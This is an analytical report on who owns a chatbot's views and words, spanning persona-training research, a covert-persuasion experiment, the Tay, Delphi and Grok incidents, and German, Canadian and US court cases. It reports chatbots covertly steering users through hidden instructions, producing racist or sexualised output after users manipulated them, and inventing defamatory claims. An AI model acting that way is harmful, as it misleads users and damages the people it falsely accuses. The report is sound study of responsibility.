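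The trained models then favoured the same belief in questions about coping, memory and the causes of events, which the training had not covered. They chose it 31% to 41% of the time, up from an average of 16.7% before training, which is the rate expected by chance with six options. The training also changed unrelated behaviour. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained to be "incapable" chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to be "capable".

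If policy views spread in the same way, a developer could turn a chatbot against cancelling student debt by training it on the complaints of a character who thinks people should bear the consequences of their own choices, even if none of the complaints mentioned loans. Wu and colleagues did not test political views, but the persona selection model suggests that such views would spread similarly.

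Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean only a pattern of responses, and some of their results suggest that the pattern is cruder than the word implies. The models' judgements about other people changed about as much as their judgements about themselves. In one Llama model, the shift fell from about 22 percentage points to about 6 when the researchers corrected for how likely the model was to give each reply regardless of the situation. The remaining shift was no longer specific to the trained belief, so that model may have learned to prefer a certain kind of sentence.

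Such a preference would not explain why models said "I don't know" to questions they could answer, so something more general had changed. But the researchers could usually produce the same behaviour without training, by putting the belief in the prompt. It can therefore be hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it has an instilled belief or is playing an assigned role.

### How much undisclosed arguments move users

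Even if a chatbot has a position and argues for it quietly, users may not adopt it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. For eight weeks, one version had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

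The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month changed by 1 percentage point with the hidden argument and 21 points with the open conversation, and the 1-point change could easily be chance.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants with the modified version never saw a mention, even though the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Even among people who did get the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot's remarks were also brief, typically 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users still rated the modified chatbot as slightly more biased and were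 less willing to go on using it.

This is less reassuring about the situations that Pradhan and colleagues studied, where the user raises the issue and asks for help, than about chatbots that slip a political opinion into a conversation about household budgets. When someone is trying to decide what to think about student debt, a chatbot's reply can be as long and focused as an openly persuasive one, even if it does not state a side.

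Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures suggesting that conversations about politics, public policy or social issues are fairly uncommon, at about 6% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. The Velez experiment concerned a policy question, whereas Pradhan and colleagues found that models pushed their own side hardest in moral dilemmas.

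## Who is to blame for a chatbot's views under each reading?

A chatbot that opposes cancelling student debt hardly wrongs anyone. But chatbots have also praised Hitler and made racist judgements, and people then ask who is to blame. Causing a statement, being able to prevent it and being able to answer for it are different things, and may involve different people.

Blame for a statement normally requires that someone could have prevented it, which takes the power to change it and enough knowledge to see why they should. Someone who wrote a column against debt relief in 1998 helped to cause the chatbot's "no", if only very slightly, but could not have prevented it, and nobody could reasonably ask them to correct it. Developers nearly always have the power to change what a chatbot says, so most disputes are about what they knew. An executive who joined the company after the chatbot's release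 can still answer for a statement by giving reasons, a correction or compensation, even without having caused it or been able to prevent it.

### Two excuses

A company whose chatbot says something offensive might argue that it only held up a mirror:

1. The chatbot's view reproduces attitudes that people had already expressed, in its training text or in messages to it.
2. Someone who only passes on other people's attitudes is not to blame for them.
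3. The maker only passed these attitudes on.
4. So the maker is not to blame for the view.

Or it might argue that the system acted independently:

1. The system formed the view itself, and nobody at the company chose it or could have predicted it.
2. People are to blame only for what they could control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
3. So the maker is not to blame for the view.

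A company that blames society for a chatbot's statement (the mirror excuse) relies on the reflection reading, while one that blames the chatbot itself (the independence excuse) relies on the opinion reading. A company cannot use both excuses for the same statement, because a chatbot that only passes on views has not formed any of its own. Even if an excuse is right about where a view came from, the company may still be to blame.

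### Tay and its users

In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist messages, and the company took it offline. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and wrote that the tweets did not represent the company.

Users clearly caused much of what happened. Microsoft's similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users, and Motherboard reports that it never met the kind of abuse that Tay did. But the claim that Microsoft only passed on users' attitudes is much weaker, because Microsoft chose to let strangers shape the chatbot. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Microsoft's promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Microsoft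 also chose to do this on Twitter, which Motherboard points out was often a hub for abusive language.

Although Lee partly relied on the mirror excuse, he also wrote that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. The attackers can be to blame for the abuse and Microsoft for leaving the chatbot open to it, and neither side's blame reduces the other's.

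### Delphi and its crowdworkers

Delphi is a harder case for critics, because its makers built it to reproduce other people's judgements. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021. Users typed in a situation, such as ignoring a phone call from their boss, and got a short verdict, such as "It's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements from crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for pay. Most of these workers were educated white Americans (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). Some of the situations came from Reddit forums, but the workers supplied the verdicts, under instructions to follow what they took to be American moral norms (The Verge, *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit*, 2021).

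Users soon got offensive answers from Delphi. Its answer to "a white man walking towards you at night" raised no objection, but Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) reports that its answer about a black man was clearly racist. According to GeekWire, Delphi classified genocide as wrong until users added "if it makes everybody happy".

The system's makers attributed its answers to the people behind the data. Liwei Jiang told Futurism that the system was "somewhat prone to the biases of our time". A disclaimer quoted in Nautilus described the answers as "automatically extrapolated from a survey of US crowd workers". In their later paper, Jiang and colleagues write that they do not necessarily endorse the judgements they released, and that learning from many people's examples lets researchers rely less on their own values. They concede that they still had to make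 some value judgements themselves.

Delphi reproduced its workers' attitudes quite faithfully. Its verdicts matched theirs 92.8% of the time on situations it had not seen in training. GPT-4, which had not been trained on their verdicts, matched them 79.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the systems differ in other ways, but much of the difference probably comes from the makers' decision to collect these workers' verdicts and teach them to a model. Other workers or other instructions would have produced a different Delphi, so its makers selected the attitudes as well as passing them on.

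Makers can also amplify attitudes. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) report in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that Delphi's makers had three crowdworkers assess each of the model's answers and went with the majority. Suppose a developer labels training examples this way, and 60% of workers would call a certain act wrong. A majority of three will call it wrong about 65% of the time. A model that always gives the more likely verdict will then call it wrong every time, and its answers won't reflect the 40% who disagreed.

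Talat and colleagues argue that a majority is the wrong authority on moral questions. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate because the ox has a true weight to estimate. Hostility to Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, but that doesn't make it right. They also object that a verdict such as "It's wrong" is guidance on how to behave, even if Delphi's makers meant only to describe what others think. If Delphi had printed "most workers in our survey would call this wrong", the excuse that it only mirrors society would have been much stronger, because the output would have been a report of other people's views.

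The harm was also foreseeable. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan argue in a Carnegie Council article that anyone half familiar with Tay should have expected something similar. Karlan also told Futurism that the original paper had catalogued many possible biases, which was commendable but means the makers knew about the general risk. After the launch they added filters, and some of the worst answers disappeared. This shows they could change the output once they knew of a fault, but not that they could have found every fault beforehand.

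In the makers' defence, Jiang described Delphi as a research prototype and said they had not built it to give advice. A system meant to reveal the limits of machine morality has to be tested, and the public found those limits quickly. But the makers could have started with invited testers. Instead, they put a Twitter share button next to each answer, and the site received 3 million different queries within weeks.

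The mirror excuse does clear the makers of the charge that they share their chatbot's views. Nobody has shown that the people who built Tay or Delphi held the views these systems expressed, so it would be unfair to call them racists because of the outputs. If they are to blame, it is for carelessness in what they collected and released.

### Society's share

Futurism describes Delphi as a "dark mirror" that people turn away from because they dislike the reflection. The prejudices in training text are real, and people put them there. If a developer removes them from a chatbot, they still exist everywhere else. People also benefit from systems built on their collective writing, so it may seem fair for them to share responsibility for its faults.

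But "society" includes the people whom the text insults, such as the black man in the Delphi example, and it would be perverse to blame him for the prejudice that the answer repeated. Those who wrote the insults deserve more of the blame, but only for what they wrote. Someone who wrote a hundred documents in a collection of a billion would have contributed one in ten million, so hardly anyone could have prevented a chatbot's statement by writing differently. Most writers also had no idea that a company would use their words this way.

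Talat and colleagues similarly argue that each crowdworker could answer for the verdicts they had given, but that Delphi combined these into new ones the workers had never seen and could not control. The new verdicts represented people in general but no particular person, so anyone who objected to one had nobody to argue with.

It is easier to argue that society has a duty to act than that it shares the blame. Matthias notes in *The responsibility gap* that when an accident is nobody's fault, societies often spread the cost through taxes and insurance. Governments, publishers and libraries could similarly pay to add what the written record lacks, such as the opinions of people who speak Straattaal. A single developer has little commercial reason to do so. The developer would still be responsible, however, because it decides whether to release a system before anyone has done that work.

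### Responsibility gaps

The independence excuse has a longer history in philosophy, largely starting with Matthias's 2004 paper. He begins with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer hands control to the operator by supplying a manual that describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

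Machines that learn during use make it harder to blame an operator or manufacturer. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. No operator gave the lift a bad command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The delay isn't a defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over the lift to be justly held responsible, and calls this a responsibility gap.

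The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon committed a war crime, its programmers and commanders might lack the control that blame requires, and punishing the weapon would make no sense because it cannot suffer. Later defenders of the idea distinguish several gaps in responsibility: there may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, no official who must account for it to the public, or nobody who sees it as their job to prevent the next failure. A chatbot's maker could close some of these gaps but not others, for instance by compensating a user for a reply that its engineers cannot explain.

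Others, including the philosopher Daniel Tigard, deny that there is a gap. A common argument traces responsibility back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may have no control over the car when it crashes, but could have chosen not to drive. Likewise, a company chooses to release a chatbot that it cannot fully predict. Matthias partly anticipates this argument, allowing in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning. He treats that as a separate matter, partly because there may be no safer lift to sell. Companies often do have a safer option when it comes to chatbots' views. Gemini nearly always gave both sides in the Washington Post's test, so other companies could presumably have trained their models to do the same.

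Matthias also sets aside statistical knowledge, saying that knowing 97% of lifts run almost perfectly guarantees nothing about a particular error. That seems too strict for a product with millions of users. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a racist reply and users have 10 million conversations a day, the company can't predict which conversations will contain one, but it can predict that about 100 a day will and decide whether that is acceptable.

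His argument also fits most current chatbots less well than it fits the lift, because the network's internal numbers stay fixed while people use it. The developer can test the same network before release, and cannot then claim to be unaware of any bias it finds. Tay was closer to the lift because it learned from its users, but Microsoft still accepted that it should have anticipated the attack.

Developers have the best excuse when nobody has seen an effect before. The researchers who first trained models to write insecure code had little reason to expect that the models would also express a desire to harm people. A developer who does the same thing after reading their results has very good reason to expect it. So there probably are effects for which nobody is to blame, but that tends to change once people know about the problem.

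None of this depends on whether the system really holds the view. A dog may bite for reasons of its own, but people still expect the owner to explain. Even if the opinion reading is correct, it would at most add the system to the list of parties to blame.

### Can a chatbot apologise?

In late December 2025, xAI's Grok posted a sexualised image of two young girls on X at a user's request. In January 2026, several news organisations reported that the chatbot had taken responsibility for it. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) explains that a user had asked Grok for "a heartfelt apology note", and it produced one that expressed deep regret, admitted a failure in safeguards and said xAI was reviewing the matter. When someone asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok also produced one, suggesting that people who couldn't handle innovation should log off.

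The press mostly reported the first reply. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* lists the headlines, including Newsweek's report that Grok had apologised. CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. xAI itself sent Reuters only an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". Days later, Wired counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various stages of undress that Grok had published in under five minutes. X announced restrictions in mid-January (SiliconANGLE, 2026), after Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

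The two notes are hard to reconcile with the idea that such replies express Grok's own views, since Grok could hardly have been both sorry and proud. The character reading better explains why each note matched what the user had asked for, since in each request the user told the model which part to play.

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that a chatbot can offer only a rote apology, like the recording that apologises for the delay on a bank's phone line. At the other extreme is what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, which has twelve features, including that the speaker accepts responsibility, has the standing to do so, promises to reform and feels sorrow. Grok's contrite note had the wording of several of these, with an account of what had happened, a mention of the standards Grok had broken and an expression of regret.

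Magnus and colleagues argue that the wording of an apology isn't enough to make it one, because apologising is an act performed with words, like an umpire's call, and requires the right standing. They also argue that a chatbot has no beliefs about itself, since it writes "I" only because its training text is full of first-person language. This repeats the argument from origin, and it is no stronger here, because children also learn the word "I" from other people.

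Their example from Microsoft's Copilot is more convincing. A user opened a conversation by complaining that an answer from "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, though nothing in the conversation showed that it had ever given such an answer. Since anyone can get this apology by complaining, it counts for very little as an admission of fault.

Magnus and colleagues argue that Mallory's theory of make-believe does not help much either. Users who pretend that a chatbot makes assertions can learn about the world from those assertions, but pretending that it is sorry tells them only about an imaginary character. Magnus and colleagues allow that a chatbot's apologies would be informative if it apologised more for serious mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none.

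A chatbot's lack of sorrow can't be the main problem with its apology, because companies don't feel sorrow either. Microsoft's apology for Tay meant something because Lee spoke for people who could take the chatbot offline and keep it there. xAI also issued its own apology after Grok's posts in July 2025. A chatbot comes closest to this kind of apology when it admits a wrong sum and corrects it in the same conversation. But Grok could not change its own safeguards or commit xAI to a review. The Present Age complains that the headlines let executives avoid responsibility, and the headlines did give readers the false impression that someone at xAI had answered.

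### Remedies

The table sets out who could act under each reading, and which remedy fits it best.

| Reading | Who could have changed the output | Who can answer for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reflection** | The developer, by choosing different text; publishers and public bodies, slowly, by adding what is missing | The developer, for selection and release; writers, for their own words only | Data disclosure |
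| **Opinion** | The developer, by testing and retraining; perhaps the system, when a user gives it a good argument | The developer and the business that deploys it; the system, at most, by giving reasons and corrections within a conversation | Disclosure of positions |
| **Developer** | The developer; a business that writes its own system prompt | The same companies, each for its own choices | Changed training or instructions |
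| **Character** | The developer, for the Assistant; a business or user who assigns another role | The developer, for the Assistant and for which roles it permits; whoever assigned the role, for what they asked for | User education |

Disclosing training data would let outsiders analyze commercial models the way Ceron and colleagues analyzed open ones, though it would not change what the chatbots say. If a company then blamed society's writing for its chatbot's views, outsiders could check that claim.

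Changing the training is the obvious remedy when nearly everyone agrees that an answer is wrong, as with Delphi's racist verdicts. It is less suitable for contested questions such as student debt, because a developer who trains a chatbot not to answer "no" has to decide what it should say instead. Even a policy of always giving both sides requires the developer to decide which questions have two respectable sides.

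A company could disclose its model's positions by publishing how the model answers when forced to choose, for example that it opposes cancelling student debt 71% of the time. That would have helped the users whom Claude Sonnet 5 quietly steered away from a rule on pair programming. But for a model like Muse Glimmer, whose forced choices hardly affected its policy advice, such figures could lead people to see bias where there is little.

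User education is the cheapest remedy for a company and probably the least reliable. Delphi's makers eventually required visitors to tick three boxes before asking anything, but Allen and Karlan still expected ordinary users to attribute moral authority to it. Professional reporters wrote the Grok headlines more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Education also leaves the work to users, who have the least power to change what the chatbot tells other people.

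## Whose words are a chatbot's statements in law?

When a chatbot harms someone's reputation or misleads a customer, judges have to decide whether a company must answer for the chatbot's words, but not whether the chatbot believes them. The law is usually stricter about people's own statements than about other people's statements that they help to spread, so companies have good reason to argue that a chatbot only passes on what others have said. Munich Regional Court I (2026) rejected that argument from Google on 28 May 2026.

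### Two publishers and somebody else's scam

The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's search engine writes above its list of links. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. It then listed the features of the alleged scam, such as subscription traps, and advised readers what to do. Another search six days later produced a similar summary.

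Both summaries linked the publisher to disreputable companies. The publisher and its subsidiary, which sells books and magazines on technology and history, submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection to these companies, and Google offered no evidence of one. Both summaries cited a law firm's warning that concerned a different business and did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

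The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not deal with complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

In court, Google argued that it merely ran a search engine that automatically displayed other people's information. It said it did not adopt that information as its own, and so was liable only if someone had alerted it to an obvious violation. After the ruling, a spokesperson made the same point to the press, saying the summaries "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

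This is close to the reflection reading, except that an AI Overview draws on web pages found for each search as well as on what the model learned in training. That ought to make Google's argument easier, because Google can point to specific pages. But The Decoder also cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that Overviews were right 91% of the time and that the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct answers. About half of all answers were therefore correct but unsupported by the linked pages.

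### Why the court treated the summaries as Google's own

German law distinguishes between direct and indirect responsibility for an unlawful statement. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that courts have long treated ordinary search engines as only indirectly responsible, which means they have to act once someone tells them about a clear violation. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, justified this in 2018 by saying that people could not sensibly use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine cannot check every page it finds.

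The Munich judges held that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. People can find their way around the internet with a list of links, so the summaries are a convenience. Google can check a summary against its source pages without contacting anyone. The judges added that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms.

They also noted that Google's system had answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and added advice. Most importantly, it had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, including the connection with the disreputable companies. This is the strongest objection to Google's defence, because the system could not have been reflecting statements that its sources did not contain.

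The ruling also covers accusations that may have come from customers' reviews rather than being invented, such as the claim that the publishers ignored written enquiries. The court held that Google had made these its own too, because it had used them to write new statements that did not appear in the reviews in that form. If rewording is enough, Google could be directly responsible even for a fair summary of a defamatory article.

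Google also argued that people knew not to trust AI blindly and could check the links. The court compared users with people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A publisher is liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

The court also reasoned that the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites over claims those websites had never made. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, the publishers might have no remedy against anyone for a false statement that took some work to disprove. The court avoided this practical version of the responsibility gap by holding Google responsible for the words.

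The publishers did not have to show that Google had been careless, because German law allows an injunction against whoever causes such a violation, regardless of fault. Arguing that nobody could have predicted the output therefore does little to prevent an injunction. But the judges did not decide whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, since these publishers had complained twice.

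The offending text had disappeared, but that was not enough either, because Google's system constantly writes new summaries and Google could not rule out that the same claims would return. Google now faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order.

The order is a preliminary injunction, which courts grant in urgent cases on a lower standard of proof than a full trial requires. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Google announced an appeal on 12 June. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes Google as saying that the case is about "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way Overviews work. The order covers only particular claims about two companies, but most of the court's reasons would apply to any summary that makes claims its sources do not.

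### Fact and opinion in defamation law

Defamation law treats false statements of fact more severely than opinions. In Germany, a statement of fact is one that evidence could show to be true or false. An opinion expresses the speaker's attitude, so people can agree with it or reject it but can't prove it. "This lender charges graduates for loans they have already repaid" is a statement of fact. "This lender treats graduates shabbily" is mostly an opinion, and "governments should not cancel student debt" is an opinion that defames nobody.

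German courts classify a statement by how a reasonable and unbiased audience would understand it, not by what the speaker privately meant. A chatbot's sentence can therefore be an opinion in law even if the chatbot has no opinions in any other sense.

Many sentences mix fact and opinion. The Munich judges treated the claim that the publisher was "known for" dubious practices as an opinion overall. It implied that many people knew about the practices, which is a matter of fact, but calling them dubious was a judgement. The judges also treated the accusation about subscription traps as an opinion. They classified the supposed connection with the other companies as a statement of fact, along with the claim that the publisher billed customers after phone calls that had never taken place.

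Someone who makes a factual claim that seriously damages another's reputation has to show that it is true. Google relied on negative customer reviews, but the court held that anonymous complaints did not establish the facts. The publishers lost on two lesser points. The claim that they worked with a certain debt collector was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. They also objected to a statement that they sold subscriptions dishonestly, but the summaries contained no such statement, and at most readers might have inferred it.

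In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to create a general exemption from defamation law for opinions. It protected statements that nobody can prove false, but noted that someone who says "In my opinion, Jones is a liar" may be implying that they know facts to support it. If a chatbot writes "I think this lender defrauds its customers", the words "I think" would probably not protect the statement.

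### An opinion without a conviction

Even when a German court classifies a statement as an opinion, it has to weigh the speaker's freedom of expression against the other side's reputation. The Munich judges accepted that Google, although a foreign company, could in principle rely on freedom of expression, but they gave its interest less weight.

The first reason was that an AI had produced most of the opinion. The judges therefore considered it "the result of an algorithm" rather than a conviction that the people expressing it had formed. They regarded the service mainly as a business activity, and only secondarily, if at all, as an attempt to take part in public debate. The second reason was that the opinion rested on false factual claims, which reduces the protection of any opinion.

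The court rejected the reflection defence and treated the words as Google's in law. It also rejected the idea that the summary expressed anyone's conviction. The judges did not suppose that anyone at Google disliked these publishers, and by contrasting a conviction with an algorithm's result, they assumed that the machine had no conviction either. Their position is closest to the weaker form of the developer reading.

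This is a weak argument against reading chatbot outputs as opinions. Many philosophers would reply that a conviction could itself result from an algorithm, perhaps one that runs in a brain, and nobody had asked the judges to settle that question. The legal point is narrower: freedom of expression protects people who want to say what they think, and an order against this summary did not stop anyone at Google from doing so.

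Even that point has limits, because it would be odd if a company had little freedom to publish an advertising slogan just because the slogan may express nobody's conviction. Reduced protection would also be harder to justify if a company had deliberately trained its chatbot to argue for a policy, since the chatbot's answer would then reflect a choice people had made. It isn't clear how much the remark affected the result in Munich, because the false facts might have been enough by themselves.

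### Other German decisions

In September 2025, a regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a claim by its chatbot, Grok. Grok had posted on X that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money, although the group is funded by donations. The court held that xAI, rather than Grok, was responsible because the company had adopted the claim as its own by publishing it on Grok's account.

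Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered visitors' questions. Eckert (2026) reports in *Liability for AI* that the chatbot described the two managing directors, both doctors, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and in aesthetic medicine, titles they did not hold. A consumer association sued. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*.

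The claim about specialists was a plain statement of fact, so the court did not need to ask who held an opinion. It also did not matter that Aesthetify's business was cosmetic treatment rather than language models. A company that offers its customers a chatbot can be liable for what the chatbot tells them, even if the mistake came from another company's training of the model.

The Hamm judgment was not final either. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice was possible. German procedure does not allow appeals to that court from preliminary injunctions, such as those in the other cases. The highest German ruling on who is responsible for a chatbot's words may therefore come from the Hamm case, a dispute about doctors' titles.

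Vetrugno sees these decisions and one from Frankfurt as converging. The Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for an Overview under competition law. But four days after the Munich judgment, a regional court in Berlin accepted much of the defence that the Munich court had rejected (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews and AI Mode, a version of Google search that answers questions in conversation, infringed its trademarks. When users asked for "scent twins" of well-known perfumes, Google's system named cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers.

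The Berlin judges refused an injunction. They held that a reasonably attentive user understands that Google has only created a new format for search results, and does not expect it to produce its own content. They held that this would be true even if the AI did not expressly refer to its sources. They also found that Google did not determine the content of the answers, because that depended on which information published by others matched the user's question.

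*KI Flash* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that the two cases do not necessarily conflict. The Berlin answers largely kept to the search results, whereas the Munich summaries added accusations and advice. The legal tests also differ. A company can infringe a trademark only by using it in its own commercial communication, and Google does not sell perfume. The perfume company also made clear that the Berlin case did not concern whether Google had failed to act after a complaint.

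This explains the different results well enough, but the courts' descriptions of Google's role are harder to reconcile. The Munich court held Google responsible because it alone could influence the algorithms. The Berlin court found that Google did not use the trademarks because what other people had published determined the content. Both descriptions are partly true, since a developer builds the system that selects and rewrites text but does not write the web pages. A higher court will have to decide how much control makes the words a company's own. The Berlin decision came from preliminary proceedings and, like the Munich decision, does not settle the question.

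A reflection defence should be strongest in a case like Berlin's, where a user can open a link and find the same information. It is much weaker when a chatbot answers from its training alone. A person falsely accused by a chatbot cannot find the author of the accusation among billions of documents, and there may be no such author. Under the Munich court's reasoning, that would be another reason to hold the company responsible.

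### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case in which a company seemed to argue that its chatbot was independent of it. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

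British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also could not explain why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another.

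The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. This was a final decision on the claim, but it does not bind other courts. The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked. Even if the chatbot had held opinions of its own, it would have had no money to refund Moffatt and no authority to change the bereavement fare policy.

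### Is chatbot output protected speech in the United States?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, including court-awarded damages. A company can therefore try to defend a chatbot's output as protected speech instead of denying responsibility for it.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. He had talked at length with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company argued that users have a right to receive its chatbots' words, much as they have a right to watch films and play video games.

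In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal district court in Florida let most of the claims continue. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, in which Barrett asked whether a platform that leaves decisions to an AI is still expressing a human choice.

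Conway's ruling was preliminary, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Conway had doubts similar to those of the Munich judges but left open whether there was any speech to protect, whereas the Munich court considered Google's freedom of expression and gave it less weight.

The argument about users' rights deserves more attention than the question of what the machine thinks. A government that banned chatbots from arguing against student-debt cancellation would keep an argument from readers, and whether the system believed it would matter little to them. The users' rights argument is much weaker for a false accusation against a publisher, because readers gain nothing from being misled. The chatbot's lack of conviction is therefore a better reason to limit protection in a case like the one in Munich than in one about political opinions.

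A company could also argue that the output is its own speech. This argument gets stronger the more the company shapes its chatbot's views through training and instructions, but that shaping also makes it harder to claim that the words are someone else's. The company can avoid this problem by relying on users' rights, since a user can have a right to receive speech from anyone.

The American law closest to Google's reflection defence is Section 230, a 1996 statute under which online services are generally not liable for information that someone else provides. It does not cover content that the service helps to create. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text, such as a poem or a polemic, would not be protected. His remark was not a ruling, but its reasoning is close to the Munich court's.

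### A chatbot as a witness against its maker

In the United States, someone who sues for defamation usually has to show fault, which the Munich publishers did not have to do. A private person normally has to show at least carelessness. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials, and later public figures, have had to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, actual malice does not require ill will.

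In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer soon realised it was wrong. The judge held that, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The Munich court took nearly the opposite view of users' duty to check, but its case involved a Google summary that appeared in ordinary searches and whose text contained no warning about errors.

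*Starbuck v. Google* tests the requirement of malice. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued in Delaware in October 2025 over false accusations produced by Google's AI systems, including accusations of sexual assault. The suit survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim, so the ruling does not establish that Google defamed him.

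Starbuck also offers the chatbot's own statements as evidence of malice. A record of a conversation is good evidence that the system produced the words in it. If Starbuck sent such records to Google and the false claims continued, the records could also help show that people at Google knew about the problem. Neither use requires anyone to believe what the chatbot says about itself or its maker.

A chatbot's account of Google's motives is much weaker evidence. The model has no access to what executives think, only to its training, its instructions and whatever text it reads during the conversation. It may respond to leading questions with a confession because that fits the conversation, just as Grok wrote both a contrite apology and a defiant one on request. Such a confession may be no better evidence than a chatbot's trained denial that it has opinions. If the chatbot repeated an instruction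 from its system prompt, that would be more useful, because the court could check it against Google's records.

It is also unclear in what sense such a confession would be Google's. American courts usually admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, but these come from people who speak for it, such as an executive or an authorised employee. The hearsay rules, which restrict evidence of what someone said outside court, also define a statement as something a person asserts. Courts have generally asked whether a machine's output is reliable, not whether it is hearsay. A court could hold Google responsible for publishing a chatbot's words without treating the chatbot as a witness to what Google knew.

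Treating a chatbot's outputs as the machine's own opinions would not remove this difficulty. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court looked for the required state of mind in the people at the newspaper who were responsible for publishing the statement. Unless courts extend that rule to machines, Starbuck will have to show what people at Google knew, even if a probe found that Google's model had represented an accusation as false while writing it.
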